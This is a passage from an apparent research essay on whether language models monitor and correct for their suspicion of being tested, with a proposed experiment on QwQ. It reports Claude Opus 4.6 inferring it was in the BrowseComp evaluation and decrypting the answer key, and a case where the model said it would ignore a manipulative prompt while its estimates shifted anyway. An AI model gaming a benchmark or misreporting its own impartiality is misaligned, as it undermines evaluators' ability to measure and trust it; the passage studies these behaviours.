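The steering experiments show that at least some models use their representation of a test in deciding how to behave, which the pizza remark could not show. But this isn't enough for metacognition. A thermostat also uses its sensor's reading to control the heating, so a warm hand over the sensor keeps the heating off even in a cold room, and nobody would credit a thermostat with metacognition.

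A change in a model's behavior counts as metacognitive control only if it depends on a signal about the model's own processing, such as "this suspicion is distorting my answer", and not only on the judgment "this is a test". A model that suspects a test has judged its conversation, much as a thermostat measures the room. A driver who slows down when she sees a police car is likewise using knowledge of her situation. If she notices that she has been daydreaming and turns off the radio to concentrate, she is monitoring and regulating her own thinking.

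That isn't sufficient either, because a laptop responds to its own state when it slows an overheating processor. It is responding to temperature, not to how well a calculation is going, and it responds the same way whatever the user needs. Metacognitive control should depend on the quality of the processing and lead to different corrections in different circumstances. A student who notices she is tired might check her sums twice in an exam but go to bed if she were only doing a puzzle.

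Models can use the recognition of a test with some flexibility. Heidari and colleagues cite a case from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web. After ordinary searches failed, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it was in an evaluation, worked out which one, and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded on two of 1,266 problems and tried on 16 more. This was more than a fixed response like a thermostat's, because the plan combined a suspicion with knowledge of benchmarks and the ability to write code. It may also have involved some monitoring, since Opus changed its approach when the first one wasn't working. But the failed searches were in the text it was reading, so it could tell they had failed without any signal about its own processing.

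When a model says it will correct for an influence, that is poor evidence that it does. In an experiment unrelated to tests, described in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The prompt added that money would go to a good cause if the estimate was on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it was on the other. In one reply, where an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 called this an attempt at manipulation in its summarised reasoning and wrote that it would ignore it. Its estimates then went from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while it insisted that it was being honest. Comparisons across many replies, with the good cause on either side of the threshold, confirmed that most models' estimates shifted to some degree towards the side that helped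 the good cause. If a model writes "I will answer as if this were real" during a test, its answers need a similar comparison to show whether it does.

Successful control would be hard to see in a model's behaviour, because a model that noticed its suspicion of a test and set it aside would answer just as it would without the suspicion. The small effects that Knecht and colleagues found are compatible with this, but also with models never using the suspicion.

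To separate the two, researchers could use a model whose behaviour changes when they increase its suspicion internally, such as QwQ. They would increase its suspicion on a random half of the trials, but tell it on every trial that someone may have altered its suspicion and that it should correct for any effect. On requests naming real organisations, the altered model complied 56% of the time and the unaltered one 36%. If compliance fell to 36% on the altered trials and stayed at 36% on the others, the model would be correcting for a change that it could not have read in the prompt. If compliance instead fell by 20 points on both kinds of trial, the instruction would only have made the model more cautious. The model would have to answer without written reasoning, to rule out that it was only reacting to what it had written about tests.
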